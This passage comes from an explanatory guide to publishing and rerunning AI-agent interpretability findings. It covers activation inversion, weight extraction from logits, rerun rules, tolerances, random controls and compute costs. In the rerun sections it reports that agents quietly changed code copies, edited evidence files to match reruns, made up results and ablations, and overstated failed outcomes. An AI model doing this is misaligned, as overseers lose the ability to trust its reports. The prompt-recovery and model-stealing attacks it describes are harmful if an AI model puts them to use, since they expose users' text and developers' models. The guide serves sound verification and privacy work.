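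This works because different prompts give different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that this holds for standard language models, apart from a vanishingly small set of possible weights. The paper also compares 100,000 prompts with one another in six models and finds no two with the same final activation. Its algorithm, SIPIT, uses gradients to choose which token to try next. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 small's activations, taking an average of 28 seconds each, compared with over an hour when trying tokens in random order. It also recovered every prompt from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

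In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the released version of SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token. At that speed, one GPU would recover the text that produced the hypothetical cache in under three hours. The attacker needs the model's weights and a row for every position, and has both when someone publishes a cache from an open-weight model.

Choosing a larger model or a deeper layer doesn't remove the risk that someone could recover the input from stored activations. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, reconstructed general questions and doctor-patient conversations from activations after the fifth block in each of ten models. For the Qwen3 models, with up to 30 billion weights, over 98% of the recovered tokens were correct. Recovering a 100-token question took about 40 seconds. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports attacks on models with up to 70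 billion weights and inputs of up to 4,112 tokens.

Adding noise before release doesn't help much either. With moderate noise on the smallest Qwen3 model, 94.5% of the tokens that Fan and colleagues recovered from general questions were still correct. Ten times as much noise cut that to 3.6% but also ruined the model's answers, so the activations would have been useless to a reviewer.

Logits are harder to invert, although *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens from them. The invented package needs only the logits of two names per prompt.

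Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores activations should protect them as they would the text itself. The invented sentences describe no real people, so the agent can publish their activations freely. For the chat dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used activations computed from user prompts, but they took those prompts from public datasets. If a finding depends on private conversations, the publisher can repeat the experiment on public or invented text and release that cache instead. If the publisher keeps the private cache, they can use its index to find and delete a person's rows when that person asks for their text to be removed.

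### What activations reveal about a closed model

For a model whose weights are secret, activations can also expose parts of the model. The number of columns in the file gives the width. Final-layer activations reveal more, because the last step of a language model multiplies the final activation h by a matrix W to get the logits z:

z = Wh

An attacker can learn a lot about W from logits alone. The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, so the logits span only as many dimensions as the model is wide. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an attack that uses this fact to steal the whole matrix, and *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025) reports that it worked on OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. However, with only logits, an attacker can recover W only up to a change of coordinates. If the publisher also releases h, an attacker could solve for W exactly. For a width of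 7,168, this would take 7,168 linearly independent activations and their logits. At 2 bytes per number, those activations take up about 100 MB.

Activations saved from just before and just after a layer are examples of its inputs and outputs, so an outsider could use them to try to train a copy of that layer. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that extraction risk grows when attackers can access more of a model's components. A cache from one middle layer, without logits, reveals much less about the model.

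A company that won't release its activations can publish a hash of the cache with the finding, so that a reviewer who later gets access can confirm that the file hasn't changed.

The invented agent has no such secrets to protect, and its manifest gains these lines:

```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE, continued
activations_file: resid_post_7.safetensors, sha256:27be..., 46 MB
activations_format: 15000 rows x 768, 32-bit, uncompressed
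row_index: rows.csv, sha256:d94a..., prompt and position of each row
rows_dropped: 9000 padding positions (start markers kept)
claim_1_logits: logits.npy, sha256:58c3..., both names, normal and patched, all 20 runs
other_layers: not kept, regenerate with capture.py
dictionary_training_activations: not kept, recipe in sae_config.json
text_source: invented sentences, no personal data
suggested_check: 300 rows from 300 prompts, reviewer picks after release
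```

A reviewer can now test the claim about feature 4127 without running the whole experiment. They can also recompute the 87% from the saved logits, but they have to run the patching again to check whether those logits are right.

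## Rerunning the experiment and deciding whether the result matches

An outside reviewer can now run the example agent's patching code on the same model with the same sentences. If the rerun gives 84% instead of 87%, the reviewer learns little unless the rerun was fair and they decided beforehand how large a difference to accept. Even if the results match exactly, the agent's claim can still be wrong.

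### How to rerun a finding

A reviewer can have an agent rerun the experiment, but an agent that has seen the original answer may give the same answer without redoing the work. Human reviewers can also use the steps below, though most of the steps guard against things agents have done.

1. Restore the environment from the container and the package list, and check the hashes of the weights and the prompts. Bai and colleagues found that missing packages and mismatched array shapes were common causes of crashes. With the original environment in place, a crash probably comes from the code itself.
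2. Copy the code exactly. Bai and colleagues told their checking agent to do this, but it sometimes ran only a few of the functions or quietly changed the copy. Comparing the hashes of the copy and the original after the run catches such changes.
3. Make the original files read-only, so that an agent can't edit the evidence until it agrees with the rerun. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, set this rule for the agents they used as reviewers.
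4. Take out the old results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, re-examined the hardest version of CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can rerun published code. They found shortcuts in 20 of its 45 tasks, such as answers sitting in output files from an earlier run.
5. Start a fresh session without the original report. An agent that has read "87%" may copy the figure or work backwards from it. In the invented package the figure also appears in the manifest and the trace, and anyone can calculate it from the saved logits, so the reviewer has to hold those back too.
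6. Run everything more than once. A single run can't show how much the result varies, and a checking agent's verdicts vary as well. Bai and colleagues ran theirs three times and passed an item only if it passed every time.
7. Compare the results in a separate step, using a tolerance chosen before the first run. The agent that did the rerun is a poor judge of it. In repeated trials by Nadgir and colleagues, agents solved 93% of the tasks but gave their answers an average confidence of 32%, and that confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

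If the code crashes, the reviewer can correct a file path or install a missing package, but should publish every change with the result. A rerun that changes the prompts, the attention heads or the metric is a reimplementation, and the reviewer should label it as one.

### What MechEvalAgent found

Bai and colleagues built most of these rules into their checking agent, MechEvalAgent, and tested it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent had tried to reproduce a published result, such as the indirect-object circuit. In another ten, an agent had studied an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had published the other ten.

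MechEvalAgent checked whether each project's conclusions followed from its results, whether a new session could reproduce the work, and whether the finding held for a new model or new examples. The checklist for reproducibility looks like this:

| Stage | What MechEvalAgent checks |
|---|---|
| Running the code | Each block runs without an error, computes what the description says, doesn't repeat another block and serves the project's goal |
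| Repeating the experiment | The plan and walkthrough leave out no steps, the environment works, results are stable across runs, and any demo runs without hidden material |
| Comparing the results | Numbers fall within 5% of the originals, the conclusions agree, and the rerun adds nothing that the original doesn't support |

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one item, but this doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. The list has eleven items, and a project counted as failing if it failed any one of them in any of the three runs. Some items are about tidiness, and the human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent's verdicts on duplicated code only 30% to 40% of the time. In the agents' projects, many of the crashes were early errors that the agent fixed a few blocks later.

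Numbers that a rerun fails to reproduce are more worrying. For example, the correlation from the first section rose from 0.66 to 0.72 when the rerun used the full dataset. The gap exceeded the 5% limit and appeared in all three runs, yet the human expert who reviewed the project found nothing wrong. The agent gained nothing by using only 20 examples, since the full dataset gave a better score.

Three human experts went through the projects with the same checklists and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts missed. Finding the other 20 often required judgement about what a number meant. In one project, for example, the research agent reported a score of +0.13 for a neuron as if it covered the whole task, but an expert noticed that it came from the translation part alone.

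The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items. Bai and colleagues also tested a version that could read only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. These two versions agreed with the experts on about 45% of items on average. Both gave projects failing marks too readily, so a reviewer who can't run the code may raise false alarms as well as miss real problems.

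MechEvalAgent was also faster than the experts. It usually took under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human project. The experts needed an average of 1 hour for the attempts to reproduce published work, 2.3 hours for the open questions and 3.35 hours for the human repositories.

The study has serious limits. Only one expert judged each project, and all three experts were co-authors. They also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's verdicts, so they were grading their own system when they gave it average scores above 4.7 out of 5. Nobody outside the team confirmed the 51 extra problems, although anyone can verify the simpler ones, such as a missing file. Besides editing files in early tests, MechEvalAgent tended to pass projects when checklist items were vague. It works best as a first pass to help a human reviewer decide where to look.

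There is separate evidence that agents can handle the mechanical part of a rerun. In *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the best agent solved 21% of the tasks when it had to set up the environment itself. By June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues had corrected errors and shortcuts in those tasks, and the best agent solved all 39 in the new version, while four others solved 38. In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, people who worked with an agent finished a rerun in less than half the time.

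However, Siegel and colleagues took their papers from a site that hosts code that already runs. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias. The scores show that agents can rerun a good package, but many real packages are worse, and neither an agent nor a person can run a script that is missing.

### Checking the write-up against the files

Before rerunning an experiment, a reviewer can compare the write-up with the output files listed in the manifest. Zhang and colleagues show how much this comparison catches, using 117 computer science papers that they had three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) write on 13 topics, including interpretability.

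When an automatic reviewer saw only the papers, Claude Code's averaged 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All three agents' papers scored lower, by 0.42 to 0.86 points, when reviewing agents could also open the code and logs. That drop may partly reflect the change of reviewers, so the authors' own audit, in which two of them compared each paper's text with its files, is better evidence.

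Results or settings in the paper did not match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Kimi Code sometimes made up results or reported comparisons it had never run. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

Newer models have replaced all three in this study, so the rates may have changed. The check is still worth doing because it takes little judgement to see whether the number in the paper matches the one in the file. It can also expose false claims about method. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an early account of the project, describes agents that reported ablation studies their code had never run.

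Wang and colleagues scored traceability in their 16-paper test of Mechanist. They gave two other systems the same claims, and three human experts graded each system's data, design, execution and analysis. For execution, the graders asked whether the system had silently switched to a smaller dataset or tested fewer models than it should have. For analysis, they asked whether every reported result could be traced to the output of a real experiment, and whether the system had a plausible explanation for any disagreement with the original paper.

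Across the four areas, Mechanist scored roughly 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code and 31 to 38 points higher than AI Scientist, an earlier research system. In one experiment that required a particular method of steering a model, Mechanist used that method, while Claude Code substituted another. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing packages and unusual file layouts.

Two language models that graded the same work also put Mechanist first, but by smaller margins. Wang and colleagues think the human experts were better at spotting subtle mistakes in method. Wang and colleagues designed both Mechanist and the comparison, so the size of its lead is less certain than the usefulness of the questions.

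A number that traces back to a file can still be wrong, so the reviewer still has to run the code.

### Choosing a tolerance

MechEvalAgent's 5% rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much a result varies between runs. Siegel and colleagues instead ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted an agent's answer if it fell within the 95% prediction interval of those results, the range where one more run should land 95% of the time. Only 17 of their 181 questions had answers that changed between runs.

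For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on n. The formula assumes that the results follow a normal distribution.

In the invented example, suppose the reviewer generates five new sets of 1,000 sentences from the same template and runs the patching code on each. The heads restore 84%, 88%, 86%, 90% and 85% of the logit difference. The mean is 86.6%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 23.2, so the standard deviation is

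√(23.2 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.4.

For five runs t is 2.78, which gives

86.6 ± 2.78 × 2.4 × √1.2 ≈ 86.6 ± 7.3,

or about 79% to 94%. The reported 87% passes. If the agent had reported 95%, it would have failed.

Fewer reruns make the test easier to pass, which is a good reason to choose the number in advance. If the reviewer had stopped after the first three, the mean would have been 86% and the standard deviation 2 points, smaller than before. But t is 4.30 for three runs, so the interval would have been 76% to 96%, and a reported 95% would have passed.

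The test can also pass somewhat inflated figures. The 87%, the highest of 20 attempts, barely dropped in these reruns. If each rerun had come out 5.6 points lower, the mean would have been 81% and the interval about 74% to 88%, so 87% would still have passed. A pass means that an honest run could plausibly have given 87%. The best estimate in that case would be 81%, so the reviewer should publish the mean of the reruns alongside the verdict.

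A flat 5% rule would be too strict for these reruns. For a figure of 87, it would allow a difference of about 4.4 points. If the original and the rerun each vary with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, they will differ by more than 4.4 points about one time in five, even when nothing is wrong. The rule is also ambiguous. For a reported figure of 4%, it would allow a difference of 0.2 points if 5% is relative to that figure, or 5 points if it means percentage points.

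But the same 5% tolerance would be far too loose for a rerun on the stored sentences, because the code, model and inputs are all the same and rounding moves the result by less than a tenth of a point. If the reviewer gets 84% on those sentences, something has changed, and they should find out what. The invented finding therefore needs a tolerance of 0.1 points for the stored sentences and the prediction interval for new ones.

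The claim about feature 4127 needs a different rule because it is about a specific feature. On the stored activations, the search should pick 4127 again. On new sentences, a close runner-up might score higher, so the reviewer should compare the two scores before deciding that the result failed to replicate. If the reviewer has rebuilt the dictionary, the feature numbers no longer correspond to the original ones, and the reviewer has to match features by direction and effect.

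None of this helps if the two experiments measure different things, so the manifest should record which patching procedure the agent used to get its 87%.

When a result falls outside the tolerance, the reviewer can use the saved files to help find the cause. The reviewer compares the token IDs, then the activations, then the logits, to find the earliest step where the two runs differ. If all three match, the difference lies in the final calculation, as with the 20 examples.

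A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the finding is false. Mismatches are common even in fields that require authors to publish their code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) reran 4,452 replication packages and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices.

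### A wrong analysis can rerun perfectly

One objection to rerunning experiments is that bad code gives the same bad answer again. In one example from Bai and colleagues' projects, an agent looking for the indirect-object circuit chose a set of heads that retained −4.2% of the logit difference, so the model slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published result.

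Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for handling unanswerable questions, but removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. If a reviewer reran either project, the numbers would probably match.

A careful reader could catch both of these problems, but problems are much harder to catch when the numbers look good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

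Anyone who reran the same analysis on the same scan would have found the same regions, but a second scan would probably have exposed the mistake, because regions found by chance are unlikely to appear again. This is a good reason to test on new sentences as well as stored ones.

New data doesn't always help, though. The paper collects studies in which common interpretability methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanisms to explain.

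The activations of a network with random weights still carry information about the text. Each word enters the network as its own vector, and the random layers scramble these vectors without erasing them. A probe can therefore learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad film reviews. It will also score well on new reviews and with a new seed. The result is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

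The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, runs the same analysis on each, and counts the number c of copies that score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is

p = (1 + c) ÷ (B + 1).

If none of 100 random copies does as well, p is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, p is about 0.31 and the finding is unconvincing. With 20 copies the smallest possible p is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

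*The Dead Salmons* reports three such tests with 100 random copies each:

- *Sentiment.* Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell good film reviews from bad ones better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the random copies.
- *Parts of speech.* Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.
- *Locations.* Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The names' input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

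So the test can confirm a claim as well as refute one. It checks only whether training has made the information easier to read from a layer, so a layer that fails may still contain that information.

The invented finding needs its own controls. For the attention heads, the reviewer can draw 100 random sets of the same size and measure how much of the logit difference each restores. If none reaches 87%, p is again about 0.01.

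In the sentences used to test feature 4127, the repeated name always appears in the second half, just before the verb, so the feature might respond to any name in that position, repeated or not. If it does, every rerun would still match the original result, even on new sentences, because the new sentences come from the same template.

The three-name sentences can test the agent's claim. "Mary and John were at the shop, and Anna handed a book to" has a new name where the repeated one would be. If feature 4127 is as active on "Anna" as it is on the second "John", it tracks the name's position, and the claim is wrong. The check takes seconds, and the manifest already lists the file it needs.

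### Two explanations that both pass

Sometimes several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If an agent tests possible circuits by setting every node outside the circuit to 0, A alone reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does B alone. One agent could report A and another B, and each would get the same result on every rerun.

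The reviewer can test the two explanations by changing one node at a time in the intact network. Choosing the simpler one doesn't work, because they are equally simple. If the reviewer forces A to 0, the output stays correct because B still carries the input. The A-only explanation predicts an output of 0, which is wrong whenever the input is 1. Forcing B to 0 rules out the B-only explanation in the same way, so the right account includes both nodes.

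The paper also cites work showing that when researchers remove a component from a large network, other parts can compensate, which hides how much the component normally does. If a fresh agent reports a different set of heads that also restores 87%, the original agent wasn't necessarily wrong. The reviewer can test each head from both sets individually in the intact model. If several sets still fit, the finding should list them all.

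Some interpretability researchers would disagree with part of this argument because they believe a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. The paper argues that they face the same problem, since finding the one true algorithm requires evidence that excludes the others.

### Remembered answers and changing answers

Agreement from a fresh agent's rerun can still mislead, even though letting the second agent choose its own methods seems to avoid these problems. Haklay and colleagues show this with six circuits that human researchers had already explained. They had their agent explain the parts again and used GPT-5 to judge whether the new explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the possible sources of its answers made that result less convincing.

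The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which could already recall the indirect-object heads. The judge, GPT-5, showed signs of recalling them too, so it was compromised. Most of the agent's explanations didn't reuse the published terms, and many were imperfect, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the problem. The best way to detect it is to ask the model directly what it can recall before the rerun starts.

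An agent can also reach the published answer by guessing. On a task where a model has to remember which object is in which box, Claude described an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments. Researchers have explained only a small number of circuits, and many involve similar steps, so a plausible guess has a fair chance of being right.

The published answer may itself be wrong. Researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the label might have been more accurate.

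The agent's answers also changed from run to run. Haklay and colleagues analysed each circuit three times and sorted its parts into groups five times per analysis, giving 15 groupings per circuit. To score the attention heads in each grouping, they swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's output changed. Heads that do the same job should be nearly interchangeable, so a good grouping puts them together. The score runs from −1 to 1.

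For a circuit that predicts acronyms, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The human researchers' grouping scored 0.16, and the agent's best scored 0.30. If only the best run were published, the agent would appear to have beaten the human researchers, even though a typical run did much worse.

One fresh agent's verdict is therefore weak evidence, so the reviewer should run several and publish all of their answers. The swapping test needs no published explanation, so it works even on a circuit that nobody has studied. In four of the five tasks where Haklay and colleagues tried it, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the published ones. But it tests only whether the agent grouped the heads sensibly, and an agent could still describe a good group wrongly.

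### What each match establishes

For the invented finding, the reviewer can draw these conclusions:

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 87% again on the stored sentences | The published code and files produce the published number | Whether the code measures what the claim describes |
| 87% within the range from new sentences | The number isn't peculiar to the original 1,000 sentences | Whether it holds for sentences of another form |
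| No random set of heads does as well | These heads matter more than heads picked by chance | Whether another set would do equally well |
| Feature 4127 ignores new names in the same position | The feature responds to repetition, at least in this template | Whether GPT-2 small uses the feature to choose its answer |
| Several fresh agents agree | The conclusion doesn't depend on the first agent's code | Whether the agents remembered or guessed it |

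The gap in the fourth row is easy to overlook. The agent only measured correlations for feature 4127. To learn whether the model relies on the feature, the reviewer would have to remove it and see whether the logit difference falls. The agent never claimed that it would fall, so a successful rerun can't support the conclusion that the model relies on the feature.

The manifest gains the rules for the rerun and the reviewer's results:

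```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE, continued
claim_1_procedure: normal run, heads outside the set overwritten
                   with three-name activations
rerun_rules: fresh session, code read-only, report and old results removed
tolerance_stored_sentences: 0.1 points
tolerance_new_sentences: 95% prediction interval from 5 reruns
tolerances_fixed: before the first rerun

# added by the reviewer
rerun_stored_sentences: 87.0% (pass)
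reruns_new_sentences: 84, 88, 86, 90, 85; mean 86.6; 79 to 94 (pass)
control_claim_1: 100 random sets of heads, highest 38%, p = 0.01
control_claim_2: feature 4127 active on 96% of repeated names,
                 4% of new names in the same position
not_tested: effect of removing feature 4127
```

The controls and reruns add up to more than 100 repeats of the patching experiment. A reviewer can run them all on GPT-2 small with one GPU in an afternoon.

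## When the model is too large to rerun cheaply

GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, over 20,000 times as many, and a check that takes an afternoon on GPT-2 small could take anywhere from an hour to several weeks on a model that size. A check can require memory to hold the model, forward passes, dictionary training, and an agent to run it. These requirements grow for different reasons, so a reviewer who estimates each one separately may find that the check they need takes few resources.

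### Holding the model in memory

The weights have to fit in GPU memory before a reviewer can run a single prompt:

memory = weights × bytes per weight

A trillion weights at one byte each take 1,000 GB. An H200 GPU holds 141 GB, so eight hold 1,128 GB, and the weights fill 89% of that memory. At two bytes per weight, as in bfloat16, the reviewer needs about sixteen GPUs. Four-bit weights would fit on four, but unless the developer released the model in that format, the reviewer would be studying a different subject model.

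Cloud companies often rent H200s in eight-GPU machines called nodes. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) lists a CoreWeave node at $50.44 an hour and single GPUs from $3.49 an hour. IntuitionLabs (2026) puts the price of an eight-GPU H200 server at $320,000 to $420,000, enough to rent the node continuously for nine to eleven months, so buying one makes little sense for an occasional rerun.

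The newest open-weight models need more than one node. *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), a listing by the hosting company Phala, gives that model's size as 1.6 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs twelve GPUs across two nodes, and Kimi K3 needs twenty GPUs across three nodes, at about $151 an hour. V4 Pro uses only 49 billion weights to process each token, which reduces computation, but the reviewer still pays for enough GPUs to hold all 1.6 trillion.

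### Counting the forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model over one prompt. Computing the 87% in the invented finding takes three passes per prompt (normal, three-name and patched), or 3,000 for the 1,000 prompts. Five reruns on new sentences add 15,000, and the 100 random sets of heads add 100,000. The total is 118,000 passes of 15 tokens each, or about 1.8 million tokens.

A patching sweep costs far more. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the agent overlooked an important head, and so patches every head at every position, one at a time:

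passes = heads × positions × prompts

For GPT-2 small that is 144 × 15 × 1,000, or about 2.2 million passes. A model with 61 layers of 128 heads has 7,808 heads, and the same sweep takes

7,808 × 15 × 1,000 ≈ 117 million passes,

or 1.76 billion tokens.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives a measured speed for a model of about that size. On Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights, one eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations from one layer. At that speed the sweep takes

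1,760,000,000 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 125,000 seconds,

or 35 hours. That is 280 GPU-hours and about $1,760 at CoreWeave's price. The 118,000 passes for the headline number and its controls would take about two minutes, much less time than it takes to load the model.

Few reviewers would reach that speed. Goodfire reached it by modifying SGLang, and estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week instead of six hours, about 28 times as long. At the slower speed, the sweep would occupy a node for 41 days and cost about $49,000, but the headline number and controls would still take only an hour.

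Patching heads is also harder than reading activations. The model was split across eight GPUs, and Goodfire read the activations after the GPUs had combined their results. To patch one head, the reviewer has to change the calculation before the results are combined, on whichever GPU holds that head.

The 14,000 figure applies to text that already exists. A model can process many existing tokens at once, but it generates new ones one at a time, which is much slower. Checking a finding about long generated answers therefore takes less compute time if the package includes the generated tokens.

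The reviewer can also shorten the sweep without approximating. A patch in layer 30 leaves the first 29 layers unchanged, so the program can reuse their results from the normal run, which saves about half the work on average. A patch at the tenth token can't affect the first nine, and reusing their results saves almost half of what remains. Together these cut the sweep to roughly a quarter of the work, but someone has to write the code, and reusing results can change the rounding slightly.

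### Training a dictionary

For a very large model, producing the activations costs more than training the dictionary on them. Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which took ten nodes about six hours. At $50.44 per node-hour, that comes to about $3,000.

The training cost follows from the dictionary's size. A dictionary with F features for activations of width d has about 2dF weights, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token:

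operations ≈ 6 × 2dF × tokens

With d = 7,168, F = 131,072 and 3 billion tokens, this gives 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 running at half its peak speed does about 5 × 10¹⁴ per second, so it would finish in 19 hours. At the October rental price of $2.74 an hour (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026), the training would cost about $51. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would cost around $500, well below the cost of collecting the activations.

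Measured costs for smaller models are modest too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes training a 131,072-feature dictionary for an 8-billion-weight model on a single GPU. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training a dictionary on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one H100 and cost $33. At that rate, the four rebuilds in the invented package would cost under $100 if each used a billion tokens.

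Estimates like these can easily be off by a factor of three. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports that training a dictionary took 116 A100 GPU-hours for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 352 for one with 1.5 billion, using the same text and the same ratio of features to width.

Testing the dictionaries can also take more compute than training them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates that training its 16 language-model dictionaries took about 84 H100-hours and that evaluating them, including many intermediate versions, took 500 to 650. A reviewer who only wants to know whether feature 4127 reappears can skip most of the evaluation.

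Training a dictionary on less text saves money, and the loss in measured quality can be small. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary for Qwen3-8B trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.984 on a measure of how well the model still predicts text when it uses the rebuilt activations, compared with 0.989 for one trained on 500 million. But according to the paper's subtitle, similar behaviour does not guarantee the same features. If a dictionary rebuilt on less text has no match for feature 4127, the reviewer can't tell whether the finding is fragile or the rebuild was undertrained.

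### Full sets of dictionaries

Costs rise steeply when a finding depends on dictionaries for every layer. *Gemma Scope* reports using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for more than 400 dictionaries. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so a fifth of that is about 35,000 hours on an H100 at half speed, or $96,000 at current rents. Storing the activations costs extra. Google DeepMind hasn't published a compute figure for Gemma Scope 2, but it trained over a trillion dictionary weights, compared with hundreds of billions for the first collection.

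For each layer of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at three points, in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity. Doing the same for a 61-layer model would require 61 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 732 dictionaries. If each took the 19 hours estimated above, training them would cost about $38,000, or ten times that at a more realistic speed.

Cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the model's computation, are much larger than ordinary dictionaries with the same number of features. Each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. With a million features spread evenly over 61 layers, a feature writes to 31 layers on average, so the transcoder has about 230 billion weights, compared with 14 billion for ordinary dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues started from trained single-layer dictionaries to save time and used code that skips inactive features, but still trained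 cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights.

Companies released most of the large collections. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion weights, and Goodfire has published two dictionaries for the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1. But one Hugging Face user trained dictionaries for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-weight model, released as *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. The user trained each one on 110 million tokens of code, compared with 4 to 16 billion tokens of general text for those in Google's *Gemma Scope*. Individuals can therefore build a narrow set, but very few could reproduce *Gemma Scope*.

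### Paying for the agent

The agent usually accounts for the smallest part of the cost. Many agents resend the whole conversation to the language model with each call, so input tokens make up most of the agent's cost. An agent that makes 100 calls averaging 50,000 input tokens sends 5 million tokens, which cost $7.50 at Phala's price for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Writing 1,000 tokens per call adds about 50 cents.

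Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are Claude agents that propose ways of training a model to behave better, run the training and improve on the results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a language-model cost of about $4 per agent-hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. An earlier project, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), spent $18,000 on 800 agent-hours, or about $22 an hour including compute.

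In the study by Bai and colleagues, human experts needed 2.2 hours to check a project, which would cost $330 at $150 an hour. Half an hour of an agent's time costs $2 to $11. An automated reviewer therefore removes most of the labour cost, but the GPU bill for a patching sweep is the same whether a person or an agent requests it.

### Cheaper checks and what they give up

These are the alternatives to a full sweep of the 7,808-head model. A cell is one head at one position, averaged over the 1,000 prompts. The times assume Goodfire's speed.

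| Check | Passes | Time on one node | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | 117 million | 35 hours | interactions between heads |
| Headline number only | 3,000 | 3 seconds | heads the agent overlooked |
| 300 random cells | 300,000 | 5 minutes | rare errors |
| Gradient approximation | 2,000 forward, 1,000 backward | seconds | heads whose effect has levelled off |

Reviewers should first rerun only the headline number, 87%, because that tests the claim the publisher made. This can't show whether a different set of heads would have done better. Reviewers should also avoid rerunning only the numbers that look odd. That saves money, but a wrong result that fits expectations never gets rerun. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which used Claude Code to write code, took 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours to produce its published numbers and reran experiments selectively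 when results disagreed with earlier ones.

**A random sample of cells.** As with stored activations, 300 random checks will probably expose widespread errors. But most heads have almost no effect on any one task, so the sample will be mostly values near zero. If the original sweep wrongly scored one important cell as unimportant, the sample has a 300 in 117,120 chance of including it, or about 0.3%. The reviewer should therefore rerun every cell the finding relies on and sample the rest at random.

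**Gradient approximation.** A gradient measures how fast the logit difference changes as an activation changes. Multiplying it by the size of the patch gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the head's normal activation, a′ is the replacement, and g is the gradient at a. One backward pass gives g for every head and position at once, so the number of passes no longer depends on the number of heads.

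The gradient estimate is inaccurate when the effect isn't linear. Suppose a later part of the model turns a signal a into 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the patch moves a from 4 to 0. The output falls from 0.98 to 0.50, a change of 0.48. But the curve is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of 0.018, so the estimate is only 4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.07. A reviewer who uses gradients to choose which heads to patch would probably skip this one. Multiplying 4 by the average slope at five evenly spaced points between 0 and 4 gives 0.48, for about five times the compute.

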